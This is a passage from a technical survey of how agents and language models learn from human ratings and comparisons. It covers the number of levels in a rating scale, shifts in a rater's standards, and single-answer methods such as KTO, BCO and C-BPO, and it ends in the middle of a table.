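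Softening the comparisons helped on both tasks tested with moderate scoring errors. With larger errors, it helped the robot arm press a button but gave no extra benefit for the running cheetah. In a small test with people, about 300 scores were enough to teach the arm to press the button. The paper reports two users in one place and four in another, so it offers little evidence about how well the method handles differences between people.

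Converting ratings into comparisons doesn't alone correct for a rater's changing standards. If a rater gives a mediocre episode a 7 in the first hour and a better one a 5 in the third, the resulting comparison wrongly favours the mediocre episode.

### Comparing only ratings given close together

GUIDE's continuous ratings have no fixed levels, but they depend on a stable personal scale just as categorical ratings do. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) avoids this dependence by comparing ratings only if the trainer gave them within a few seconds of each other. Its purpose is to improve the model that GUIDE uses in place of the trainer once the trainer has left.

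Ji and Chen reused the ratings from GUIDE's 50 participants, who had each spent 5 minutes on a bowling game, 10 minutes on a treasure hunt and 10 minutes on hide-and-seek. They found moments that looked almost identical on screen but that the same person had rated very differently at different times. They attribute this to raters changing their standards, for example by praising exploration early on and expecting progress later. But carelessness or slow reactions could produce the same pattern.

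The method has four steps:

1. It takes ten consecutive ratings, which cover five seconds.
2. It forms all 45 possible pairs and treats the clip with the higher rating in each pair as the preferred one.
3. If two ratings differ by less than 5% of the full range, it records no preference.
4. It trains a reward model on these comparisons, with a separate model for each person.

If a trainer's leniency changes slowly, it is nearly constant over five seconds and cancels out, as it does in a direct comparison. However, the method never directly compares early behaviour with late behaviour, so the reward model has to learn how they compare from many small local differences.

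A second version, *Pref-GUIDE Voting*, also deals with differences between people. The reward models of all 50 people vote on each pair of clips, and the result becomes the label. If the models disagree, the label is close to 0.5.

The researchers let the agents that people had trained with GUIDE continue learning without people, for 15 minutes in bowling and 50 minutes in the other two games. For the 15 trainers with the best scores on cognitive tests, the individual version beat GUIDE in all three games. Among all 50 trainers, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure hunt. Comparing ratings given close together can't correct for feedback that is poor even within five seconds.

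The voting version did best in every game for both groups. In the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek, it also beat an agent trained on expert-designed rewards. But each of its agents used feedback from all 50 people, whereas a GUIDE agent had only one person's. To test whether the extra data explained the gain, Ji and Chen trained a single reward model on everyone's data combined. It did better than voting in bowling but not in the two harder games.

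The best evidence for the five-second windows is that performance fell when the researchers removed them, even with the 15 best trainers. Performance also fell without the no-preference rule, because the reward model began to learn from meaningless differences between ratings.

### Asking how much better

A trainer can also compare two clips and say how large the difference is. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) gave people a slider with one behaviour at each end. The middle means both are equally good, and either end means a strong preference for the behaviour there.

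This reintroduces a personal scale, because some people push the slider to the end more readily than others. Wilde and colleagues therefore estimate a number α for each person, between 0 and 1. The slider position is

difference in reward / (α × largest possible difference)

and it stops at the end of the scale. If the largest possible difference is 10, a person with α = 1 who sees a difference of 4 moves the slider to 0.4. A person with α = 0.5 moves it to 0.8.

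In two experiments, 18 and 14 people taught a robot arm how they wanted it to serve a drink. They answered ten questions with the slider and ten by choosing "A", "B" or "about equal". Reward functions learned from the slider predicted people's later slider answers significantly better than those learned from the choices. But participants did not like the resulting robot behaviour significantly more, and they found the slider slightly harder to use and no more expressive. The slider's extra information improved the reward functions, but the task may have been too simple for this to affect which behaviour the robot chose.

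People who compare chatbot answers often choose a grade such as "slightly better", "better" or "much better". A designer then has to decide how much more a "much better" counts than a "slightly better", just as they have to choose numbers for the levels of a rating scale. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, let the program learn the boundaries between the grades from the data, together with the reward model.

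Suppose answer A's predicted reward is 2 points higher than B's, and the program has set the lower boundaries for "slightly better", "better" and "much better" at 0.5, 1.5 and 3. The difference falls in the range for "better", but people's judgements vary, so a rater could also choose any of the other grades.

| Judgement of answer A | Probability |
|---|---|
| about equal or worse | 0.18 |
| slightly better | 0.20 |
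| better | 0.35 |
| much better | 0.27 |

Afsharrad and colleagues compared their method with three older ones that use fixed numbers for the grades. They trained three language models on two datasets and scored them on two benchmarks. Their main version had the best average in 7 of the 12 combinations, and an older method did in four. When they changed every label by one grade to imitate poor calibration, accuracy on one benchmark stayed between 0.81 and 0.85, compared with 0.84 for the original labels. But the method uses the same boundaries between grades for every rater, so it can't learn that one person's "better" is another's "much better".

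### Both kinds of label for the same answers

Most studies can't separate the effect of asking for ratings or comparisons from the effect of the data, because their ratings and comparisons come from different datasets. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both for the same pairs of chatbot answers in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Annotators rated each answer on five-point scales for helpfulness and other qualities, then said which answer was better and by how much. They could not declare a tie, but they could reject both answers as invalid.

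The two kinds of label largely agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of the preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, the annotators still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time. This is direct evidence that comparisons can detect differences a five-point scale misses.

Wang and colleagues then trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter language model and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model must score the better of two answers higher.

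| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, without their strength | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by their strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings, followed by weighted comparisons | 93.7 |

Ratings and weighted comparisons performed about equally well, even though the benchmark consists entirely of comparisons. However, annotators saw both answers when they rated them, so they could use each answer as a reference for the other. The result may not apply to people who rate one answer at a time.

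Comparisons had some inconsistency too. Before the researchers removed outlying judgements, annotators agreed only moderately on the direction and strength of their preferences. They also preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. This may be because people favour what they read last, or because stronger models wrote more of the second answers. The gap was about the same size in the ratings, so if order caused it, order affected both kinds of label.

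Wang and colleagues also tried converting ratings into comparisons, as Liu and colleagues had done for robots, but got relatively poor results in early experiments. They suspect that people approach the task differently when they rate answers individually. Two answers that both deserve a 3 may not be equally good, and the conversion cannot recover the difference.

The reward model trained on ratings generally gave scores between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful, so a designer could use it to discard every answer below a chosen standard. The scores from the best model trained with comparisons ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 and were meaningful only relative to those of other answers to the same prompt.

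Training on ratings first and comparisons afterwards produced the highest score in the table. *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* had proposed the same order for robots, so that ratings would quickly teach the broad difference between good and bad behaviour and comparisons would then refine it.

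## How many levels a rating scale should have

A person may rate two chatbot answers 3 on a five-point scale even though they prefer one of them. A scale with more levels could record that preference if people can use the extra levels consistently. The number of levels can affect how much work the trainer does, how quickly the agent learns and how well it eventually performs. A scale that helps with one of these may not help with the others.

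### Information in one rating

The information in a rating can be measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. A trainer who makes no mistakes and uses all K levels equally often gives log₂K bits per rating, which is 1 bit for two levels and 2.32 bits for five.

Mistakes reduce this amount. If the trainer picks the right level with probability p, and otherwise picks any of the others with equal probability, a rating carries

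log₂K − p × log₂(1/p) − (1 − p) × log₂((K − 1)/(1 − p))

bits. The first three rows of the table use this formula. In the last row, the trainer's mistakes always land on a neighbouring level.

| Levels | Ratings that are right | Mistakes | Bits per rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | the other level | 0.28 |
| 5 | 50% | any other level | 0.32 |
| 5 | 45% | any other level | 0.23 |
| 5 | 50% | a neighbouring level | 0.99 |

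If a mistaken rating is equally likely to be any of the other levels, a five-level scale carries more information than a two-level scale used with 80% accuracy only if the trainer is right at least 48% of the time. But a trainer who means to give a 4 is much more likely to give a 3 or a 5 than a 1. If all mistakes are off by just one level, a five-level rating that is right half the time carries more than three times as much information as the two-level rating. A learning method benefits from this extra information only if it allows for near misses, for example by treating the levels as ordered.

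Adding levels to a scale produces a similar gain in real ratings, but the gain soon stops. *How many bits per rating?* (Kluver, Nguyen and colleagues, 2012) estimates how much a rating reveals about a person's preferences. For an existing set of film ratings, the estimate is 0.42 bits with two levels, 0.83 with six and 0.81 with ten.

Counting pairs of clips gives the same pattern. Suppose a trainer rates 100 clips without mistakes and spreads them evenly across the levels. With two levels, the ratings order 2,500 of the 4,950 possible pairs. With five levels they order 4,000, and with ten they order 4,500. Going from two levels to five therefore adds three times as many ordered pairs as going from five to ten.

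### When everything earns the top level

A rating is informative only if the trainer might have given a different one. If a trainer calls 90% of an agent's actions good, each rating carries at most 0.47 bits, even if the trainer makes no mistakes. At 99% the limit is 0.08 bits, and at 100% it is zero. This is a ceiling effect, in which the ratings no longer show where the agent might still improve.

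At the robot's junction, both going forward and turning right lead to the dock, so a trainer with two levels might call both good. What happens next depends on the learning method:

- In TAMER, the forecasts for both actions approach +1, and the choice between them comes down to small leftover differences.
- In the version of Advise that assumes one right action, the action with more "good" ratings wins, which may simply be the one the robot has tried more often.
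- In COACH, equal praise for every action cancels out on average, so the policy has no consistent direction in which to improve.
- In R4, the loss never compares two clips from the same level.

A third level, such as "excellent" for the shorter route, would let the trainer distinguish the two routes. But extra levels only postpone the problem, because a good enough agent will eventually earn the top level every time.

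### How consistently people use more levels

*From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”* (Yu, Aronson and colleagues, 2023) compared a two-level scale with an eleven-level one. Ninety people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a green button. Each clip showed a single movement. Half the people chose "good" or "bad", and the other half chose a number from 0 to 10. Everyone saw 100 clips twice, without being told that clips would repeat, so the researchers could check whether people gave the same clip the same rating.

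The table compares the results with what people would achieve by choosing every level equally often at random.

| Scale | What counts as agreement | Agreement with own earlier rating | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | same rating | 76.3% | 50% |
| Eleven levels | same rating | 25.2% | 9% |
| Eleven levels | within one point | 58.2% | 26% |
| Eleven levels | within two points | 77.7% | 40% |

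People repeated their exact rating far less often on the longer scale, but most of the changes were small. If a difference of up to two points counts as agreement, people were equally consistent on both scales, even though agreement by chance was less likely on the longer one. The chance figures are only rough, because people rarely use a scale evenly, and ratings that bunch together agree by chance more often.

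Participants' standards also changed between the two viewings. The average rating shifted noticeably for 33 of the 45 people with two levels and 41 of the 45 with eleven. Most of the shifts were upwards, although the clips were identical. The change was statistically significant for 15 people with two levels and 27 with eleven. A finer scale makes such changes easier to detect, so the larger number of significant changes doesn't prove that people with eleven levels were less stable.

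People also differed more from each other on the eleven-level scale. A typical participant's ratings differed significantly from those of 84% of the others, compared with 58% on the two-level scale.

Yu and colleagues then checked whether the ratings matched the quantities that learning algorithms try to estimate. They calculated three such quantities for each movement from a trained agent's values:

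- its Q-value as a share of the total for all available actions, as a target for TAMER
- its rank among the available actions, as a target for policy shaping
- its advantage, as a target for COACH

The two scales did not differ significantly in how well ratings correlated with any of the three targets (p = 0.97, 0.75 and 0.81). This contradicts the researchers' prediction that eleven-level ratings would match the targets less well. But it isn't evidence that the extra levels helped, and with 45 people per scale, the test could have missed a modest difference.

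Studies of questionnaires usually measure consistency differently, and by their measures longer scales do better. Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, asked 149 people, mostly students, to rate five aspects of the service at a shop or restaurant they had visited. Each person answered the same questions on 11 scales, ten with 2 to 11 levels and one with 101, and 129 of them did so again one to three weeks later. Participants also rated each scale from 0 to 100. The table shows some of the results.

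| Levels | Correlation between first and second answers | Correlation with overall verdict | Easy to use | Quick to use | Lets people express their feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 79 | 87 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 81 | 87 | 40 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 84 | 85 | 64 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 82 | 84 | 69 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 83 | 83 | 76 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 77 | 78 | 73 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 74 | 71 | 79 |

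The two-level scale was significantly less reliable over time than scales with six to ten levels. The differences in the next column, a measure of validity, were not significant. Preston and Colman recommend seven, nine or ten levels in general, but suggest five or even three when people are short of time.

These results are consistent with the low exact agreement that Yu and colleagues found. If someone changes a 7 to an 8, the correlation barely falls, but the two ratings no longer agree exactly. For an agent, the better measure depends on how the learning method handles small differences between ratings.

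Researchers have disagreed about the best scale length for decades. Of the earlier studies that Preston and Colman review, one found that reliability and validity did not depend on the number of levels, and another recommended more than twenty. Lozano, García-Cueto and Muñiz (2008), in *Effect of the Number of Response Categories on the Reliability and Validity*, recommend between four and seven levels because they found little benefit beyond seven. They also warn that a scale with more levels than people can tell apart may add measurement error.

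This research covers considered opinions about services or attitudes. Someone rating a moving robot has less time and may have to give hundreds of ratings, so the best number of levels could be lower.

### The trainer's effort

Participants in Yu and colleagues' study did not take much longer to rate with more levels. Sessions averaged 29 minutes 22 seconds with two levels and 29 minutes 56 seconds with eleven, a difference of about a sixth of a second per rating. These times include the instructions and ten minutes of video, and they don't measure how tiring the choices were.

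Kluver and colleagues propose weighing information against time by measuring "preference bits per second". They estimate that a two-level rating carries about half as much information as a six-level one, so it would have to take about half as long to be equally efficient. That is unlikely if people spend most of their time watching the clip, but more plausible if they spend most of it choosing a rating, as they might for a short text.

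Preston and Colman's participants felt that shorter scales were quicker to use, though scales with up to ten levels differed little in speed. Their main complaint about two-level scales was that they couldn't say what they thought. The eight people who rated robots for Kharyal and colleagues seem to have felt the same, since none of them used fewer than four levels even though they could have used just two.

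### Learning from a limited number of ratings

More informative ratings should let an agent learn faster, but only if the algorithm can interpret them. TAMER can take any number as a rating, but Yu and colleagues point out that researchers have tested such methods mostly with two or three levels; COACH's robot, for example, used three. On a scale from 0 to 10, the line between criticism and praise isn't obvious, because a 6 may be praise from a strict trainer and criticism from a generous one.

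Their method, STEADY (short for "Stabilizing TEacher Assessment DYnamics"), finds the dividing line for each trainer. It sorts the ratings into a positive and a negative group:

1. It places each of the first 20 ratings in the positive group if it is above the trainer's average, and otherwise in the negative group.
2. It tries each later rating in both groups and keeps it in the one that leaves the two groups farther apart.
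3. If a rating could plausibly belong to either group, it also moves outlying ratings from one group to the other to reduce the overlap.
4. It gives the rating a weight that depends on its position within its group, and passes the weight to the learning algorithm with a plus or minus sign.

The distance in the second step is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the ratings in one group would have to move to match those in the other. When the groups don't overlap, it is the difference between their averages. Suppose a strict trainer's positive ratings so far are 7, 8 and 9, the negative ones are 2, 3 and 4, and the next rating is a 6. Putting the 6 in the positive group gives averages of 7.5 and 3, which are 4.5 apart. Putting it in the negative group gives averages of 8 and 3.75, which are only 4.25 apart. The 6 therefore counts as praise, because the positive group gives the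 larger distance.

A more generous trainer might have given positive ratings of 9, 9 and 10 and negative ratings of 6, 7 and 7. A new 7 from this trainer counts as criticism, because the group means are 2.58 apart if it joins the negative group and only 2.08 apart if it joins the positive one.

The weights preserve some of the extra detail. A rating gets a weight above 1 if it is farther from the other group than its own group's average is, and a weight of at most 1 otherwise.

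Yu and colleagues trained a TAMER agent on each participant's ratings and ran it ten times on the real robot. Total environment reward could range from −50 to 14.

| Ratings given to TAMER | Average reward compared with STEADY |
|---|---|
| Two levels | 4.22 lower |
| Eleven levels, minus 5 | 5.12 lower |
| Eleven levels, with anything above 5 counted as good | 4.99 lower |
| Eleven levels, with anything above the trainer's recent average counted as good | 6.07 lower |

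All four differences were significant. Without STEADY, the eleven-level ratings produced slightly worse averages than the two-level ones, so the gain came from how the algorithm processed the extra levels. Subtracting 5 keeps the size of each rating but ignores personal standards, while using the trainer's recent average accounts for personal standards but loses the size. Neither method was enough alone, although the experiment doesn't show which part of STEADY produced the gain.

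TAMER learned from each rating only once, so the result measures how much an agent can learn from 200 ratings. Longer training might have narrowed the gap. The participants rated recordings of a partly trained robot, so they never saw their own agent improve. Raters' standards are most likely to change when they see that improvement.

Simulations of machine translation show how coarse ratings can become before learning suffers. In *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) trained systems to translate German and Chinese talks into English. After each translation, the system received a score s between 0 and 1 for overlap with a human translation. The researchers rounded this score to

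round(g × s) / g

which leaves g + 1 levels. They varied g from 1 to 10 and gave each system one pass through the training sentences.

With exact scores, the average translation improved by 2.8 points out of 100 for German and 1.1 for Chinese. Rounding to six or more levels made no difference. Below six, the improvement shrank with each reduction, but it was still at least one point with two levels. Most translations scored much closer to 0 than to 1, so the upper levels were often empty and the systems were effectively learning from fewer levels than the scale had.

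Inconsistent ratings did more harm than coarse ones. Nguyen and colleagues measured how much people's ratings of the same translation vary and added the same amount of random variation to the scores. The improvement fell by about 30% for both languages. Designers should probably favour more reliable ratings over a finer scale if they have to choose.

The simulations also modelled harsh and generous raters by raising each score to a power. A generous rater with a power of 0.25 turns scores of 0.3 and 0.5 into 0.74 and 0.84. This skew reduced the improvement by at most 7%, because the two scores still differ. On a six-level scale, however, both round to 0.8, so a generous rater can create a ceiling effect well before the translations are good.

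*Machine Translation System Selection from Bandit Feedback* (2020) tested how well an algorithm could choose among several translation systems, which takes less detailed feedback than improving one. It reports no significant difference between using exact scores and using scores sorted into five equal levels.

### The quality of the finished agent

The effect of the number of levels on a fully trained agent is less clear. *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced RbRL, includes the only one of these tests in which a person rated behaviour on every scale length from two to eight. The task was to make a simulated cheetah run, and scales with three to seven levels produced better agents than those with two or eight. The paper's explanation is that a rater struggles to attach a clear meaning to each of eight levels, so the ratings become inconsistent. But the only rater was one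 of the researchers, and three runs per scale are too few to establish where the best range begins or ends.

The paper also reports tests with simulated ratings, averaged over ten runs. On a two-legged walker, more levels produced better agents, and agents trained with five or six levels beat those trained on comparisons. On a four-legged robot, more levels made performance worse, and only agents trained with two or three levels beat those trained on comparisons. A program assigned the ratings without mistakes, so human confusion can't explain this decline.

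The placement of the levels may be one cause. The program divided the range of possible rewards into equal parts. If a clip can earn up to 50 points and there are two levels, "good" begins at 25, and an untrained agent whose clips earn between 0 and 10 will receive only "bad" ratings. With six levels, the first boundary is at 8.3, so a few clips get a higher rating. More levels can therefore help early in training, but they can also leave very few examples at each of the higher levels.

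In *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Rose, White and colleagues (2025) tested where to place the boundaries between rating levels. For the cheetah, they set the nominal maximum reward at 15, 20, 25 or 30 and divided it equally between the levels, so a higher maximum represents a stricter rater. The best maximum for RbRL depended on the number of levels. It was 25 for two levels, which puts the boundary at 12.5, and 20 for six.

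They also tried a different formula for the probability of each rating, based on how far a clip's rescaled return, R̃, is from the middle of each interval:

P(level i) ∝ e^[−k × (R̃ − middle of interval i)²]

The new formula gives the same probabilities as RbRL's original when all the intervals are equally wide. When they aren't, it changes the return at which two neighbouring levels are equally likely. Suppose "bad" covers returns from 0 to 0.75 and "good" covers 0.75 to 1. A clip with a return of 0.7 lies in the "bad" interval but is closer to the middle of "good", so the new formula makes "good" more likely than "bad". With this formula, a maximum of 15 was best for both two and six levels, and performance depended less on the boundaries overall.

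Other results from Rose and colleagues cast doubt on the earlier trends. The table shows average rewards with RbRL's original formula and k = 1, the setting they recommend.

| Task | Two levels | Six levels |
|---|---|---|
| Walker | 923 | 931 |
| Four-legged robot | 149 | 478 |
| Cheetah | 481 | 413 |

On the four-legged robot, six levels did better than two at all five values of k tested, which reverses the earlier result. However, the scores with six levels varied widely between runs. On the cheetah, two levels did better at four of the five values.

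The best number of levels also changed with settings unrelated to the trainer. In separate runs on the walker, Rose and colleagues varied the learning rate, which controls how much the program adjusts a network at each step.

| Learning rate | 2 levels | 3 levels | 4 levels | 5 levels | 6 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 639 | 602 | **836** | 769 | 583 |
| 0.0003 | 468 | 505 | 703 | 626 | **791** |
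| 0.0001 | 550 | 589 | 606 | 753 | **779** |
| 0.00001 | 356 | 579 | 522 | **802** | 415 |

Four, five and six levels were each the best choice at least once, but two levels never were. With only three runs per cell, some of these differences are probably due to chance. Finding that five levels worked best in one such experiment would give a designer little reason to expect the same in another.

Wu and colleagues tested scales with two to six levels on six simulated tasks. Their agents did better than ones trained directly on the environment reward only when the number of levels suited the task. Someone who needs human ratings because there is no environment reward can't choose the best number of levels this way.

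Using a learning method that is less sensitive to the number of levels may be better than searching for the right number. When Kharyal and colleagues varied the number of levels for the simulated arm, RbRL's results changed considerably, while R4's stayed about the same, probably because R4 has no boundaries to adjust. The test covered one task and used simulated ratings, so it doesn't show how well R4 would work with ratings from a person who finds a long scale confusing.

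One comparison from language models favours a shorter scale. *CoRPO* (2025) compared rewards from 0 to 10 with a four-level scale of −2, −1, 1 and 2. With the shorter scale, the average score over 16 attempts at each task rose from 0.37 to 0.56, but the chance that at least one attempt would succeed fell slightly, from 0.85 to 0.83. The model became more consistent on tasks like those it trained on, but could not solve more of them.

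*CoRPO* attributes the improvement to a stronger learning signal, because small amounts of partial credit produce only tiny updates. But the shorter scale also has negative values and a gap between −1 and 1 that separates bad answers from good ones, and either of these might have helped.

### Scales that change during training

The most useful distinctions change as an agent learns. At first, the trainer needs to tell terrible behaviour from slightly less terrible behaviour. Later, those differences hardly matter, and the trainer needs to tell good behaviour from excellent behaviour.

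In R4's simulated tests, the scale changed in this way on most tasks. The walking robot's scale, for example, shrank from 16 levels to 10. A clip could earn up to 1,000 points, and eight of the original levels covered clips that earned less than 100, compared with three of the later ones. Each new level was made up of whole levels from the old scale, such as 0 to 10, 10 to 20 and 20 to 30, so the earlier ratings remained valid.

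Merging levels discards detail but can't create a contradiction. Splitting a level is harder, because someone has to review the old clips to decide where each belongs. Adding a level at either end is easy if the new clip is better or worse than anything before it. In R4, a new lowest level raises the number of every other level by one and leaves their order unchanged.

A new top level also lets trainers rate a run above the old maximum. Suppose a trainer has rated every successful run "good" and then sees the robot take a clearly better route. The trainer can rate that run "excellent", and the earlier ratings remain correct. If the trainer instead becomes stricter and rates ordinary successes "bad", the new ratings contradict the old ones.

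The evidence doesn't show how much the changing scale contributed to R4's results. Kharyal and colleagues tested the effects of when ratings were requested and which clips were chosen, but not the effect of changing the scale. R4's largest lead over other methods came on the humanoid robot, where it used the same 14 levels throughout. The human participants could add levels, but they rated a fixed set of recordings, so the study doesn't show how people would extend a scale while watching an agent improve.

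## Thumbs up and thumbs down in training language models

Most chatbots let users rate an answer on a scale with only two levels, thumbs-up and thumbs-down. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that just 1–3% of users ever press either button. Each press rates one answer to one prompt, and usually nobody has rated a second answer to the same prompt. In the terms used so far, the prompt is the state, the answer is the action and the language model is the policy.

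### From one verdict to an update

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a popular way to train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from a common training goal. The model earns a reward for good answers and pays a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from a reference model, which is usually a copy of itself from before this stage of training. The model that best meets this goal gives each answer with probability

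π(answer) ∝ π_ref(answer) × e^(reward / β)

Solving for the reward gives β × ln(π / π_ref), plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Every trained model therefore implies a reward for each answer, which one can read from the ratio

r = ln(π(answer) / π_ref(answer))

The value of r is 0.69 for an answer that the new model gives twice as often as the reference model does, and −0.69 for one that it gives half as often.

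When two answers to the same prompt are compared, the unknown constant cancels out. With a single answer it doesn't, so the algorithm needs something to measure r against. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) borrows a reference point from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge uncertain outcomes as gains or losses relative to such a point. In Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), the reference point z is the average r of the answers the current model would give. The difference r − z is an implied advantage because it compares one answer with the model's average.

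With σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)), the loss for an approved answer is

1 − σ(β × (r − z))

and the loss for a rejected answer is

1 − σ(β × (z − r))

Training lowers the loss by raising r for approved answers and lowering it for rejected ones. The resulting update has the same form as COACH's:

θ ← θ + α × s × ∇log π(answer | prompt)

The quantity s replaces the trainer's rating f. It equals β × σ × (1 − σ) for a thumbs-up and −β × σ × (1 − σ) for a thumbs-down.

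Suppose a model has three possible answers to a prompt, and a user rates the detailed one. The current model gives that answer with probability 0.4, up from 0.3 in the reference model, so r = ln(0.4 / 0.3) = 0.288. Averaging r over all three answers, weighted by their current probabilities, gives z = 0.026. With α and β both at 1, σ(r − z) = σ(0.262) = 0.565 and s = 0.565 × 0.435 = 0.246. If the model has one preference number per answer, as in the COACH example, a thumbs-up raises the number for the detailed answer by 0.246 × 0.6 = 0.15 and lowers the other two by 0.10 and 0.05.

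| Answer | Reference model | Current model | After a thumbs-up for "detailed" | After a thumbs-down for "detailed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| brief | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.357 | 0.443 |
| detailed | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.456 | 0.346 |
| evasive | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.187 | 0.211 |

The thumbs-down also makes the evasive answer slightly more likely, because it carries no information about which other answer the user would have liked.

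A real language model has too many possible answers to average over, and generating new ones is slow. KTO instead estimates the reference point z by pairing each prompt in a training batch with the answer to a different prompt and averaging r over these mismatched pairs, using 0 if the average is negative. If the model has started to favour cheerful phrases everywhere, r also rises for the mismatched answers, so z rises and the loss hardly falls. Because z is the same for the whole batch, r − z only roughly approximates the advantage.

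### Rating as classification

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, treat the problem as predicting which button the user pressed. In their method, BCO, the predicted probability of a thumbs-up is σ(β × (r − d)), where d is halfway between the average r of approved answers and the average r of rejected ones. The loss is the usual cross-entropy:

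- −ln σ(β × (r − d)) for an approved answer
- −ln σ(β × (d − r)) for a rejected answer

Jung and colleagues prove that this loss is always higher than DPO's would be on the same answers arranged in pairs. Write a for β × (r − d) of the approved answer and b for β × (d − r) of the rejected one. DPO's loss is ln(1 + e^(−(a+b))). BCO's is the logarithm of

(1 + e^(−a)) × (1 + e^(−b)) = 1 + e^(−(a+b)) + e^(−a) + e^(−b)

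which has two extra positive terms. Pushing BCO's loss down therefore also lowers a ceiling on DPO's. The reference point tightens the ceiling. If β × r is 3 for the approved answer and 1 for the rejected one, the extra terms add up to 2.77 without a reference point and 0.74 with one at 2, halfway between them.

KTO and BCO differ most in how they treat surprising ratings. The table shows s, the size and direction of the push, with β = 1.

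| r minus the reference point | KTO, thumbs-up | BCO, thumbs-up | KTO, thumbs-down | BCO, thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | +0.02 | +0.98 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| 0 | +0.25 | +0.50 | −0.25 | −0.50 |
| +4 | +0.02 | +0.02 | −0.02 | −0.98 |

When a user approves an answer that the model has learned to avoid, BCO makes a large correction and KTO makes almost none. Ethayarajh and colleagues see KTO's small correction as protection against mislabelled data, but acknowledge that it may also limit learning from correct ratings that are hard to fit.

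BCO's proof assumes that approved and rejected answers respond to the same mix of prompts. That assumption fails for a chatbot that writes well and codes badly, because its thumbs-up will come mostly from writing prompts and its thumbs-down mostly from coding prompts. To correct for this, Jung and colleagues train a small classifier to estimate the probability p that a prompt came from the approved set, and multiply the loss for each rejected answer by p / (1 − p). A rejected answer to a coding prompt with p = 0.2 gets a weight of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, and one to a writing prompt with p = 0.8 gets a weight of 4. This balances the two sets, but it gives the least weight to rejected answers on the kinds of prompt where answers are rejected most often.

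### The first results

The original experiments used models that are now well out of date. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a small open model, Zephyr, on pairs of chatbot answers. DPO used the answers as pairs, while KTO used them one at a time, counting the preferred answer as a thumbs-up and the other as a thumbs-down.

| Training | Maths word problems (GSM8K) | Varied reasoning (BigBench-Hard) |
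|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO, one answer from each pair | 50.0 | 49.9 |
| KTO with a logarithm in the loss, as in BCO | 42.5 | 43.2 |

KTO also worked when the data had far fewer approved answers than disapproved ones. With a different model, it did at least as well as DPO even after the researchers discarded 90% of the approved answers, as long as they gave the remaining ones more weight.

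Jung and colleagues found weaknesses in KTO when approved and rejected answers came from different kinds of prompt. KTO failed to improve a small model, StableLM, on two of three datasets, whereas BCO improved it on all three. On the third dataset, StableLM's answers beat GPT-3.5's in 12.2% of cases after training with plain cross-entropy, and in 16.2% after training with the reference point and the prompt weights. The two studies reached different conclusions about whether a logarithm in the loss helps, but they used different models, data and reference points.

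Both studies derived their thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels from other kinds of feedback rather than real clicks. Ethayarajh and colleagues split each comparison into a thumbs-up for the preferred response and a thumbs-down for the other, while Jung and colleagues counted a helpfulness score of 5 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down. The experiments show that a model can learn from ratings of single responses, but they didn't use ratings from the small, self-selected group of people who volunteer them.

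### Learning one user's taste

When users disagree, KTO tends to train the model towards the majority's preferences, which is a drawback for anyone with unusual ones. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of loss to one person at a time. Its method, C-BPO, treats texts the user has written as approved and texts by other people as rejected, so users don't have to rate anything.

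Other people's texts are not all bad examples, though. They also contain correct grammar, sensible structure and habits that the user shares, and a model that learns to avoid those gets worse. Suppose that a share p of the other people's texts could just as well have come from the user. Their average "rejected" loss is then a mixture:

L(others) = p × L(own) + (1 − p) × L(different)

Here L(own) is the loss the user's own texts would have if they counted as rejected, and L(different) is the loss for the texts that really do differ from the user's. Only the last of these is useful for training, and rearranging gives

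L(different) = (L(others) − p × L(own)) / (1 − p)

If L(others) is 0.9, L(own) is 1.6 and p is 0.25, the corrected loss is (0.9 − 0.4) / 0.75 = 0.67. C-BPO sets the corrected loss to 0 if it is negative, then adds it to the ordinary loss for the user's approved texts.

To estimate p, Ma and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish the user's texts from everyone else's. They divide its average score on other people's texts by its average score on texts by the user that they left out of its training. Averages of 0.2 and 0.8 would give a p of 0.25.

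The experiments tested the method on five writing tasks with Mistral-7B, a small open model. The scores are for ROUGE-1, which measures how many words the model's text shares with what the user wrote.

| Training | Abstracts | Reviews | Forum posts | Headlines | Paper titles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General training, not personalised | 0.357 | 0.289 | 0.253 | 0.200 | 0.514 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the user's texts | 0.378 | 0.319 | 0.278 | 0.203 | 0.510 |
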